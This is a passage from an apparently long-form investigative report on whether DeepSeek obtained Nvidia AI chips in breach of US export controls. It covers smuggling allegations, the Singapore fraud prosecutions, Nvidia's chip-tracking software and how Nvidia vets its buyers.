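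Nvidia is accused of designing these chips to fit just under the limits, and nobody disputes that it did. "Loophole" is a loaded word for this, because BIS chose and published the limits, and a limit on performance implies that slower chips are allowed. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) has a better argument about consequences, writing in a July 2025 letter that the H20 had "directly enabled" the development of R1. A model that reasons at length generates a lot of text for each answer, which depends heavily on fast memory, and the H20 has fast memory. If the committee is right, the controls failed in this case without anyone breaking them, and the remedy was a stricter rule.

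Chips sold lawfully can still be used unlawfully. The same letter cites a separate American rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China, and puts the threshold at about 4,550 H20s in one system. It alleges that Tencent probably exceeded this when it trained its Hunyuan-Large model. SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek is more than six times the threshold, but the chips count only if they are in a single system, and the estimate doesn't cover how DeepSeek arranged them.

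### Help from Nvidia's engineers

Moolenaar made a different accusation on 28 January 2026, in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He said that Nvidia's records showed "extensive technical support" for DeepSeek, and that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek get nearly the best performance in the world out of the slowed-down H800s (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

Moolenaar writes that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped to achieve DeepSeek's gains in training, but the two passages he quotes are weaker evidence than they look. One attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives a figure of 2.788 million H800 hours. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) treats the first phrase as Nvidia's description, but both passages also appear in DeepSeek's December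 2024 technical report, where DeepSeek is describing its own work. They show that someone at Nvidia had read the report and was pleased with it. Moolenaar may have documents that prove Nvidia's staff helped, but he does not quote them.

His other two examples involve models that DeepSeek had already trained, so neither could have helped with that training. Nvidia proposed to offer DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a package that makes a model easy to run on Nvidia's chips, and it used R1 to write low-level code for its processors. Nvidia announced both in early 2025.

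Moolenaar does not claim that any of this was illegal. He concedes that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time, that no public information identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as a civilian customer entitled to standard support. The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users, and he argues that Nvidia cannot give that assurance about any Chinese buyer if it could not tell that DeepSeek would end up helping the Chinese military.

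Moolenaar's evidence for the military connection comes mainly from an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which drew on Chinese procurement records. Units of the People's Liberation Army have reportedly begun to use DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and mobilisation offices. But anyone can download these models for free, so the army could use them without dealing with DeepSeek. This makes it harder to blame Nvidia for failing to foresee the military use. It also strengthens Moolenaar's case for strict rules, because checks on a buyer cannot control who uses a model that the buyer gives away.

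Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese army to depend on American technology. It did not address the charge about its engineers. The cooperation between Nvidia and DeepSeek, whatever its extent, had cooled by early 2026, when DeepSeek gave American chipmakers no early access to its next model, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*.

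### Smuggled H100s

The 10,000 H100s are the only chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia could never have sold in China without a licence. If DeepSeek had them in China, somebody probably broke the law. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

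In November 2026 Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' forensic study *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which infers from a model's published weights (the numbers it has learned) what sort of chip its developer began training it on. DeepSeek's V3 matches the Hopper generation, which fits DeepSeek's account and smuggled chips equally well, because the method cannot tell an H800 from an H100 or H200. DePue also estimates from V3's size and training data that the final training run needed between 2,000 and 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

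DeepSeek therefore did not need a secret stock of H100s for V3's final run. It may still have used one for experiments or for serving its customers, which can take more chips than the final run. Hsu's guilty plea proves that H100s reached China illegally, but not that DeepSeek received any. Much as in the summer of 2025, an official alleges that it did, Nvidia disputes this, and no published records settle the matter.

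### Smuggled Blackwell chips

The accusation about Blackwell chips is newer, and it is more serious because the United States has never allowed their sale to China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand of them. Nvidia called the report's account of dismantled data centres far-fetched. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers allegedly took the equipment apart only after server companies had inspected it. Tom's Hardware adds that they reportedly preferred servers with eight chips to Nvidia's large GB200 racks, which are harder to move unnoticed.

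Two months later an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration backed the central claim. The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American hardware. This time Nvidia declined to comment.

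If DeepSeek did try to remove the traces, it missed some. It released the model, V4, in two versions in April 2026, and DePue examined both. A developer begins by filling a new model with random numbers, which the chip's processing units generate in parallel. The arrangement of the numbers therefore depends on how many units the chip has, as well as on the "seed" that starts the sequence. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint remnant of the originals. DePue searched some six trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced that remnant.

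With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue calculates that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For each of the six Chinese models he links to Blackwell, the strongest evidence is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. V4-Flash, the smaller version, matches a B200 or B300, with 148 processing units, and DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwell hardware. V4-Pro, the larger version, matches a GB200 or GB300, with 152. The only other explanation he found was a specially configured AMD chip, which he rules out for V4-Flash and considers very unlikely for V4-Pro.

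This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It directly identifies only the hardware used to start the models, but a developer would have little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips and V4-Flash 1,000 to 1,500, although his ranges are wide. The total is consistent with the "several thousand" reported the previous December.

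DePue adds that he cannot tell where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. DeepSeek could have rented them. Chinese companies use Blackwell chips abroad on a large scale, and he cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. Such an arrangement may have been legal before November 2026.

V4-Pro's match with the GB200 counts slightly against the smuggling allegation, because GB200s usually come in large racks, which smugglers reportedly avoid. V4-Flash matches the type they reportedly prefer. Both clues are weak, since a determined smuggler can move a rack. The claim that the chips were in China still rests on unnamed sources, including an official who would not explain the intelligence. DeepSeek's use of Blackwell chips is about as well established as it can be from outside the company, but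 the smuggling allegation remains unproven.

### The Singapore billing figures

The committee repeatedly examined Singapore in its search for DeepSeek's suppliers. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion there in fiscal 2025, or 18 percent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore were under 2 percent, or at most $2.6 billion. At least $21 billion of the billing was therefore for goods that went elsewhere. In February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore represented less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to large enterprises and the government, AsiaOne reports.

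The timing also looked suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware, Singapore's share of billings (which the article calls shipments) was only 5 percent in the middle of fiscal 2023, before the October 2022 controls. An illegal route to China might explain the later rise. The AI boom, which began at about the same time and multiplied Nvidia's revenue almost fivefold in two years, might also explain it if the American companies buying most heavily paid through offices in Singapore.

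That is roughly Nvidia's explanation, and some of the later evidence fits it. Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and on that basis more than two-thirds comes from American companies, as Caro notes. The gap also seems too large to be explained by smuggling. Even the $5 billion at the upper end of the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for 2024 would account for less than a quarter of it, and only if every smuggled chip had been billed in Singapore.

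Nvidia could settle most of the question by publishing who the Singapore customers were and where their goods went, which is close to what the committee asked for. This would not show where the chips are now, because Nvidia's delivery is often only the first of several. Nvidia now reports by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, but a company's headquarters is an even worse indicator of where its chips are.

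### The Singapore fraud prosecutions

Singapore's own criminal case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, and the third, Li Ming, was a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026.

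According to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell three suppliers (Dell, Supermicro and Asus) that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies, and added money-laundering charges against the three Aperia executives. Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). According to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, Wei faces 11 charges and allegedly spent more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a house.

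The latest charges, brought on 13 November 2026, raised the number of defendants to five people and six companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, was an officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. He faces 41 charges, one per transaction, of consenting to money laundering by the two firms, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be more than 7,300, about as many as in Hsu's case in Texas.

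Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have to prove that the defendants lied to their suppliers, not that the servers reached China. Tom's Hardware described the first arrests more broadly, as being for illegally routing Nvidia chips to China. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) confirms that servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, but police were still trying to establish whether they went any further. The investigation also covers Megaspeed, which had not been charged by then. The charges, as Chua reports them, do not connect any server with DeepSeek, although lawmakers in Washington cited the case in their inquiry into DeepSeek's chips.

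The servers also do not explain the billing gap, because Aperia bought from server makers, and Nvidia had presumably already sold the chips to those companies and invoiced them wherever they do their purchasing. Convictions would support Nvidia's account in one respect, by showing that buyers deceived the companies between them and Nvidia.

The first four defendants had entered no pleas by 1 July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), so no verdict is close. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The ministry complains that Supermicro, one of the alleged victims, "provided limited cooperation", and that the US Justice Department and FBI have offered little help despite repeated requests since 2025. It doesn't explain Supermicro's reluctance. American prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, which may have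 made the company wary of answering questions from foreign police.

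## What Nvidia can know about a chip after it is sold

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the Aperia defendants of lying to their suppliers about who would keep the servers. A supplier can usually catch such a lie only after delivery, by checking where the machines went. In a spring 2025 report on a planned bill against chip smuggling, Reuters wrote that Nvidia "has publicly claimed it cannot track its products after they are sold".

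Nvidia's later statements are narrower. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator began asking whether the H20 had tracking or shutdown features, Nvidia said its chips had "No kill switches. No spyware", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). About a week later, anonymous sources said that American investigators were hiding trackers in shipments of AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* quotes Nvidia's response: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." In December 2025 Nvidia wrote that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology". In these statements, Nvidia denies hidden hardware. They would still be true if software on a server reported the server's location, and the December statement appeared in the announcement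 of a program that can do roughly that.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a fuller answer under oath before two House committees on 2 December 2026. The committees published the transcript five days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Asked whether Nvidia knows the location of every export-controlled chip it has sold, Teter replied, "Every one? No" (Bardella, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*, 2026). He explained that the chips have no inherent tracking mechanism and that Nvidia sells them through several channels (AsiaOne, *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales*, 2026).

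Few manufacturers could say where all their products are, so Teter's answer is unsurprising. The broader claim that Nvidia cannot track its products is harder to assess, because it could mean that Nvidia has no technical means of finding them, has no contractual right to look, or has chosen not to.

### Records, repairs and reports from partners

Nvidia and the server makers can match a serial number to a sale. If customs officers seize a server in Hong Kong, its serial number should identify the first buyer, and investigators can trace later sales from there. But the record does not change when the server moves, and labels are easy to copy. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers with Nvidia chips. An inspector who only compared labels with a list could then count missing servers as present.

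A repair request is better evidence, because it connects a particular machine with a person and an address. A request from Shenzhen to fix a server sold to a Malaysian business would be an obvious warning sign of diversion. However, Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) reports that Nvidia does not support unauthorised products. Owners of smuggled servers therefore go to independent repair shops in Shenzhen, and Nvidia never hears about the faults.

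A lack of repair requests could also be a sign that a buyer no longer has its chips. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a data centre with 2,000 busy chips would have about one interruption a day. Many would not require new parts, but it would be odd for a buyer of that size to request no repairs in a year. The server maker usually handles these requests, so Nvidia would have to ask it for the figures.

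Nvidia can learn much less from software downloads. It can log the network address that requests a copy of CUDA, its free programming software, but one copy can serve thousands of machines, and the user can hide the address. Many people in China also own older Nvidia chips legally, so a download from Shenzhen is normal. A paid support contract identifies the customer and may reveal the type of chip, so a smuggler has good reason to avoid one.

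Nvidia depends on its partners to identify smaller buyers. Teter testified that Nvidia often knows who a server maker's customer is, though "Not 100 per cent", and that it is much harder to know who rents chips from a cloud company. In December 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia after the Commerce Department asked how Nvidia's chips had ended up in China, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had got past Supermicro's recent inspections.

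Smugglers may exaggerate their skill, but their accounts are easier to believe now that prosecutors in New York allege that a buyer fooled auditors with thousands of replicas. The allegation also makes Huang's "no evidence" remark of May 2025 harder to defend. The press had reported both the government's request and the smugglers' accounts five months before he made it.

Outsiders sometimes know more than Nvidia or its partners, so it is useful that Nvidia has promised to follow up credible tips. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* notes this promise. But a company that waits for tips will mainly learn about smugglers who have fallen out with someone. If the reports about hidden trackers are right, American investigators can follow a shipment without telling Nvidia.

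### Site inspections

Nvidia also visits some customers after delivery to check whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be, a practice it calls "post-shipment verification". Teter conceded that these checks did not cover every chip at Megaspeed. Bardella, a former adviser to a House oversight committee, cites this as evidence that Nvidia's chips "are not all accounted for".

A check does not have to cover every chip to be useful. Suppose a buyer has secretly resold one server in ten, and inspectors choose 20 at random from the sales list. The chance that all 20 are still there is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so the inspectors have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only one server in a hundred has been resold, that chance falls to 18 percent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a front company that ships most of its servers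 to China than an employee who sells a few.

These odds depend on the inspectors getting into the site, choosing the servers themselves and switching them on. In October 2025 an Nvidia team could not complete a check at one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. Teter has said he does not object to giving Congress the data from the Megaspeed checks. That data may show how many servers the inspectors examined and how they chose them.

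Even a perfect inspection shows only what is there on the day of the visit. DeepSeek's alleged suppliers reportedly took servers apart after the inspectors left. Inspectors also cannot tell who is renting running servers by looking at them.

### Fleet Intelligence

Data from the chips themselves could fill the gaps between visits. Nvidia's data-centre chips do not send it their location automatically, but its Fleet Intelligence software can collect data from them if the operator agrees. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It works as follows:

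1. The operator asks Nvidia for access and installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips.
2. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors, along with details of the server's processor, memory, network and software. It cannot change any settings.
3. The agent sends the readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The operator sees its chips there on a dashboard, grouped by site.
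4. On the newer chips, the agent also collects measurements of the chip's built-in software, which the chip signs with a digital certificate of its own. Nvidia's verification service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check, called attestation, runs daily or on request.
5. The operator can download reports on its chips, including the results of these checks.

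The agent's code is public, so an operator can see exactly what it collects. According to Nvidia's developer page, the agent can also work offline and save the data to a local file instead of sending it. TechSpot points out that Nvidia could see a chip running in a forbidden country but would have no way to turn it off.

Nvidia has changed its account of what the software is for. Its December 2025 announcement discussed keeping data centres running and saving energy, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could help prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia's release post in May 2026 again discussed faults and efficiency.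 When MIT Technology Review asked about smuggling in October 2026, Nvidia did not answer directly but said governments and journalists had found "insignificant diversion".

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue its site inspections. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" the software to help detect and prevent smuggling. That may always have been one of the software's purposes, but it was not the one Nvidia gave its customers for most of the software's first year.

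The software would probably be good at exposing replicas, because a dummy server can carry a copied label but has no genuine chip to sign the daily check. However, attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips can send readings, but without attestation, an operator who controls the server could write a program to send false ones. The software is therefore weakest on Hopper chips, which are the chips in most of the American smuggling cases.

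Few chips are enrolled. Nvidia says the number is more than 100,000, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that it has not said how many chips are installed altogether. At $35,000 a chip, the server price from the California case, Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025 would equal roughly three million chips, even after a generous deduction for its other products. It has sold many more since then. The enrolled chips are therefore at most a few percent of the total, and a smuggler is unlikely to have volunteered any of them.

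The new requirement should help with that last problem, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds. The Southeast Asian company in the New York case allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, and a buyer presenting itself that way might not count as a neocloud.

Where the software is compulsory, a smuggler can remove the agent or unplug the server, but Nvidia can see that the chips have stopped reporting. A single missing chip has probably broken down, but if 500 disappear from the dashboard in the same week, Nvidia has a good reason to send an inspector.

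### Location from response times

Attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a request and measures how long the reply takes. The signal has to go both ways, so the distance can be no more than half the journey time multiplied by the signal's speed:

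distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

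A slow reply shows much less. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the landmark, including Shenzhen, Beijing or the building next door. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because internet traffic often takes a detour and a busy server may be slow to respond. The landmark should therefore send many requests and use the fastest reply. Delays can only add time, so one reply in 10 milliseconds is enough to rule out Shenzhen, even if all the others took longer.

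With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. A landmark in Hong Kong would be especially useful. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replied to that landmark in two milliseconds, it would have to be within 200 km of Hong Kong, and Nvidia would have proof that it had left Malaysia. But the holder could hide this by delaying the reply or blocking the landmark. Because a holder can always make a chip look further away than it is, the method is better at confirming that honest customers still have their chips than at finding stolen ones.

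Making a chip look nearer is much harder. Someone could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen, but the landmark can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and requiring the chip to sign it with a secret key stored inside it. The computer in Singapore does not have the key, and forwarding the request to Shenzhen takes too long. Voltgrid News, relaying an article in Tech Times, warns that well-resourced adversaries could still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. One way might be to extract the key. This is a serious worry if the adversary is the Chinese state, but less so if it is a trading company.

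Nvidia has published no accuracy figures for Fleet Intelligence. The best estimate for the general method, locating a chip from its response times, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. An unexplained delay of about a third of a millisecond corresponds to that distance, so the network and the chip both have to respond very quickly. In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2006) located ordinary computers from response times with a median error of under 25 km in Western Europe and under 100 km in the United States. Nobody was trying to disguise where those computers were, and accuracy is likely to be worse in regions with fewer landmarks and less direct cables.

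An error of 20 miles is too large to distinguish two neighbouring data centres, or even to tell reliably whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia. It is easily small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which matters most for detecting smuggling. But even an exact location would not show who is using a chip over the internet, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip leaving the place it is supposed to be.

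Nvidia has the technical means to track at least those Blackwell chips whose operators cooperate. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill he supports. But Nvidia has no way to find a chip whose owner keeps it offline or refuses to install the tracking software. It is therefore fair to say that Nvidia cannot track every chip, but too broad to say that it cannot track its products.

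### Contractual rights and Nvidia's choices

Contracts do not seem to have been a big obstacle either, at least with direct customers. Nvidia's inspectors have visited customers' sites, and Nvidia is now making Fleet Intelligence a condition for a whole class of buyers. It can do this because those buyers badly want its chips. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install the software would help get sales approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

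The problem is worse further down the supply chain, where Nvidia has no contract with the buyer, although it could require server makers and distributors to pass the condition on. A company that buys servers second-hand has not agreed to the condition, and one that is already breaking export law is unlikely to care about breaching a contract. Contractual rights would therefore help Nvidia notice missing servers but not recover them.

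The remaining explanation is that Nvidia chose to check on chips it had sold less than it could have. Saying it chose not to check at all would be too strong, because it asked for spot checks in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed. But in May 2025, when the smugglers' accounts were already public, Fortune reported that Huang was relying on customers to monitor themselves. And for nearly a year after announcing software that could show which country a chip was in, Nvidia let customers decide whether to install it.

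What Nvidia learns after a sale matters legally because buyers come back, and a discovery about last year's servers can be a red flag for this year's order. A letter to Teter, published by the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, cites BIS guidance that turning a blind eye can be "an aggravating factor in an enforcement proceeding". Weak monitoring alone doesn't show deliberate ignorance. Investigators would need evidence that someone at Nvidia avoided a check because of what it might reveal, and the published accounts of Teter's testimony contain none.

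Asked whether Nvidia had verified all of its licensed H200 shipments to China, Teter said, "I don't think we have." He knew of no reviews inside China, according to AsiaOne, and said that Fleet Intelligence was not well suited to Hopper chips. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), which cites the transcript by page, adds that Teter had initiated no follow-up inspections and could not recall whether the licences required any.

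Nvidia had not had long to make them. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that no H200s had yet been sold to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and ByteDance and Tencent received their first in August. Teter also described the number shipped as relatively small, though that depends on the comparison. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China for the third quarter, which would be about 100,000 chips at the $23,000 a chip in Hsu's order. The three American smuggling cases with clear dollar figures come to about 30,000 chips in total.

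Teter had sent draft licence terms to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to ask whether they could comply, so Nvidia could not blame a long supply chain for not knowing who used the H200s. He also testified that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms, so Nvidia was weighing how much to ask about users against the risk of losing the sale. Better tracking would have helped only a little, because the H200s were allowed to be in China. It is still unclear whether anyone other than the approved customers was using them, and to find out, Nvidia would have had to send inspectors or ask the customers for their records.

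## How Nvidia checks its buyers and who answers for the checks

Nvidia has the most control over a chip before the sale, when it can still refuse the buyer. Huang told the Senate that a global team works "every day to evaluate potential sales, conduct due diligence, and identify red flags". His written statement did not cover how big the team is, what it asks buyers or how many sales it has stopped. The best public evidence of how these checks work comes from smuggling cases in which a check failed, and from the sworn interviews that two House committees held with Huang on 1 December 2026 and with Teter the next day. Huang's interview lasted more than 11 hours, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

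### Owners, money and end use

Nvidia reviews prospective customers before selling to them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter told the committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure raised concerns during its review. The reviewers may have looked into these facts and been satisfied, or they may have given them little weight.

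A cloud company with no revenue may still be legitimate, because it has to buy chips before it can rent them out, and honest start-ups do so with loans or investors' money. But a seller that does not find out who is paying cannot rule out that the money is coming from China. In Hsu's case, The Wire China reports, two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

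At least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese owners, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. A seller that checked only which country its buyers were based in would miss this. Chinese investors can legally own an American company, and their ownership doesn't show that any chips went to China, but it is a reason to ask who will use the chips.

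The end use is the hardest thing to check because it has not happened yet. Good questions are ones that somebody other than the buyer can answer, such as where the electricity will come from. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 7,000 or so chips that Hsu first agreed to buy from Lenovo would have needed about nine megawatts, before cooling. A buyer that means to run that many chips must have a contract with a power company or a data centre, and the seller can call to confirm it. If the buyer says it plans to resell the chips, the seller knows that the end user is somebody else.

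### What Nvidia leaves to its partners

Nvidia has mostly relied on server makers and distributors to check small buyers. In May 2026, after Taiwan had begun its own operations against smuggling, Huang told reporters, "We insist our partners are compliant" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

A partner can also insist on compliance and still receive only the buyer's promise. Lenovo told The Wire China that its deal with Hsu was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, but everything Lenovo listed came from the buyer itself. The sale also needed no export licence because it took place inside the United States, so a seller that kept its toughest questions for Southeast Asia would have had little reason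 to ask them.

Nvidia can check a server maker's customers when it chooses to. Teter testified that the company had blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report. This testimony is the best evidence so far that the checks have stopped any deals. It also weakens the argument that Nvidia cannot be expected to know its partners' customers, because in these cases it learned enough about them to refuse.

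Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said that the first concern about diversion he could recall hearing inside the company "probably" involved Supermicro. He tentatively agreed that this was in 2025, and did not think it was the case for which prosecutors charged Liaw. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. If Teter heard the concern after that, Huang's remark was merely overconfident, but if he heard it earlier, Nvidia's general counsel had already heard of possible diversion when Huang spoke. The deals Nvidia blocked are also not proven cases of smuggling, and some of the buyers it turned away may have been honest.

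### The block list and the whitelist

Exporters have to check their buyers against government lists, such as the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Nvidia also keeps its own block list, to which it added Megaspeed in October 2025, although Megaspeed was not on the government's list. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar asked Teter in the interview why Nvidia had blocked the company. The block shows that Nvidia can stop selling to a company on its own judgement, without an official order or a conviction. Teter recommended the block to Huang. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," he said, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

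A smuggler whose company is on a block list can register another company, and other sellers may still have stock. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off.

In 2026, some months after Liaw's arrest, Nvidia reportedly took the opposite approach in Asia and drew up a "whitelist" of buyers it had verified. Setting up a new front company no longer helps much, because a new company must show that it is genuine before it can buy, whereas a block list lets it buy until someone finds a problem. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, and that the number of authorised customers fell by more than half. Sources told the newspaper that Nvidia had acted under pressure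 from Washington, and the push for site visits came from the White House, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

A strict check can remove honest firms along with smugglers, so the figure does not show that half of Nvidia's Asian customers were smugglers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 buyers are fronts, and a strict check removes 45 of them. It also removes half of the 950 honest firms, because they are too small or too disorganised to produce the documents. Fewer than one in ten of the 520 removed buyers was a front. The check still works well, since fronts fall from 5 percent of buyers to about 1 percent. But Nvidia loses 475 honest customers, which helps to explain why a company might not run such a check until someone pushed it to.

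Nor is a whitelist much use against a real data centre that resells some of its servers, or against a company in Texas.

### Criticism of the checks

In a June 2026 letter, Senator Warren asked what Nvidia had changed and requested answers by 18 June. She wrote that it remained unclear whether the press reports and indictments had led to "Board-level scrutiny or revisions to NVIDIA's customer diligence" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter also quoted the BIS guidance on red flags. Under that guidance, asking about a buyer's money and getting a poor answer puts the company in a worse legal position unless it then refuses the sale.

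*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported on 2 October that US administration officials had also highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. At the time, Nvidia was still calling the known diversion "insignificant".

Two months later, Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter's interview raised "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". This seems too strong if it means that Nvidia had no system, since it reviewed customers, blocked deals and kept a list. The better criticism is that the system could collect worrying facts, like those about Megaspeed's revenue and owners, without anyone becoming concerned. Moolenaar also asked Teter whether it surprised him that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than Nvidia did. The question is fair, though journalists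 can pick the few customers that look suspicious, while Nvidia's team has to review all of them.

Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that he had "great confidence" that its customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also admitted at the hearing that smuggling occurs, which is consistent with his defense of Nvidia's customers only if the smugglers buy from those customers.

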